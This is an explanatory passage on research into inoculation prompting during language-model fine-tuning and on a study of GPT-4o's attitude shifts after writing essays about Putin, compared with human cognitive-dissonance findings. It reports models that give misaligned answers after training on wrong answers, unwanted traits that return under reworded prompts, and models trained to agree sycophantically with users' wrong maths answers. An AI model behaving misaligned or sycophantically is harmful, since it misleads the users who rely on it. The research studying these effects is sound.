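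When the training instruction was repeated, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time if it had been trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers it wrote itself, compared with 21.6 percent if another model had written them. Training on its own answers also eliminated the effect of similar and opposite instructions. These results are encouraging for reinforcement learning, which also uses a model's own answers, but Qwen3-32B didn't benefit reliably in the same kind of test.

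*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that, in inoculated models, the prompts that brought back more of the behaviour also produced internal activity closer to what the training instruction had produced. The models seem to have learned to show the behaviour in a certain kind of situation, including when a prompt only loosely resembles it.

Some of the apparent success may also come from changing the prompt between training and testing, as in the first row of the table above. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reran seven of the earlier experiments. In some of them, a fixed irrelevant sentence also suppressed what the model had learned. In the Spanish and capitals experiment, irrelevant sentences didn't do this, but the real inoculation suppressed the wanted habit as well as the unwanted one. Rewording the instruction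 in thousands of ways brought back the wanted habit, but also more of the unwanted one. The rerun of the cheating experiment had problems, so it doesn't show how well that result holds up.

The loss of wanted habits can be large. In one test of a Qwen model in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), ordinary inoculation cut leakage of the unwanted trait from 0.89 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, but retention of the wanted trait fell from 89.7 to 19.3 percent. A variant reduced leakage to 0.14 and kept retention at 96.2 percent. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), by Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, describes this variant, which uses the instruction only on examples that contain the unwanted trait and shows the model clean examples under ordinary prompts. Someone therefore has to sort the examples first, and leakage rose whenever examples with the unwanted trait were left among the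 clean ones.

Suppressing an unwanted behaviour also doesn't teach a model the behaviour that should replace it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models trained to agree with users' wrong answers to maths problems, and found that inoculation rarely led them to correct those answers.

### GPT-4o writes an essay about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o different reasons for complying, without training it. They had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated topic, and then rate him on four seven-point scales. They told it to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge. In half of 900 conversations, they ordered it to write a particular essay. In the rest, much as in the human experiments, they said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them.

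The ratings below are in standard deviations from the average of all the conversations.

| Essay | Ordered | Given a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing the favourable essay than after choosing the hostile one, and that the result held for essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi. The Putin essay moved the ratings a lot even when the model had no choice, and apparent choice widened the gap by about a third, from 3.23 to 4.18 within-group standard deviations. These gaps are far larger than any in the human studies, probably partly because one model's answers vary less than those of 150 different people.

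Praise for Putin earlier in a conversation makes a model more likely to predict further praise. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the shift, but they argue that it can't explain the effect of choice, because a machine shouldn't be affected by whether someone ordered the essay. They also had another model rate the essays, and differences in quality didn't account for the effect.

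Their argument isn't quite enough, because the offer of a choice is also text the model reads. In most writing, a person who chooses to praise a politician probably likes him, while a person ordered to praise him may not. A model that had learned this pattern would rate the politician more favourably after a "free" essay, even without anything like a self or a drive for consistency. Bem thought people make roughly this inference about themselves.

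The effect may not be general either. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemma 2 to simulate three classic experiments, including Festinger's peg-turning experiment. The plain model showed no attitude change in any of them. The expected changes appeared only when the researchers added reasoning steps based on a psychological theory and carefully tuned the simulations by hand. This doesn't directly contradict the GPT-4o result, because Gemma 2 is a different model and was playing invented characters.

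The Putin study didn't change GPT-4o's weights, so a new conversation would have started with the same model and no essay to influence it. The study tested how a model responds to text in a conversation and therefore can't show that compliance during training gives a model a new disposition.

### Is an instruction like an excuse?

Both sets of results resemble the old claim that people's attitudes change less when they have an outside reason for acting. Inoculated models learned less of a behaviour when an instruction already accounted for it, and GPT-4o's ratings moved less when it was ordered to write the essay. Lehr and colleagues explicitly compare GPT-4o with people. Wichers and colleagues don't compare inoculation with forced compliance, so that comparison is only an analogy.

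The analogy is also with a human effect that may not exist. Lehr and colleagues call attitude change after such essays well replicated and say that choice strengthens it, but the experiment in 39 laboratories found that choice made no detectable difference. The model results can't support the human theory, because the mechanisms are different. In Festinger's theory, a good excuse reduces a person's discomfort, whereas in training, an instruction that elicits the behaviour reduces the prediction error, which requires no discomfort or search for an excuse.

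The two accounts disagree even about Festinger's own experiment. Wichers and colleagues' formula depends only on how much of the behaviour the instruction elicits. Nearly every student took the job at either payment, so the formula predicts that one dollar would protect their opinions about as well as twenty.
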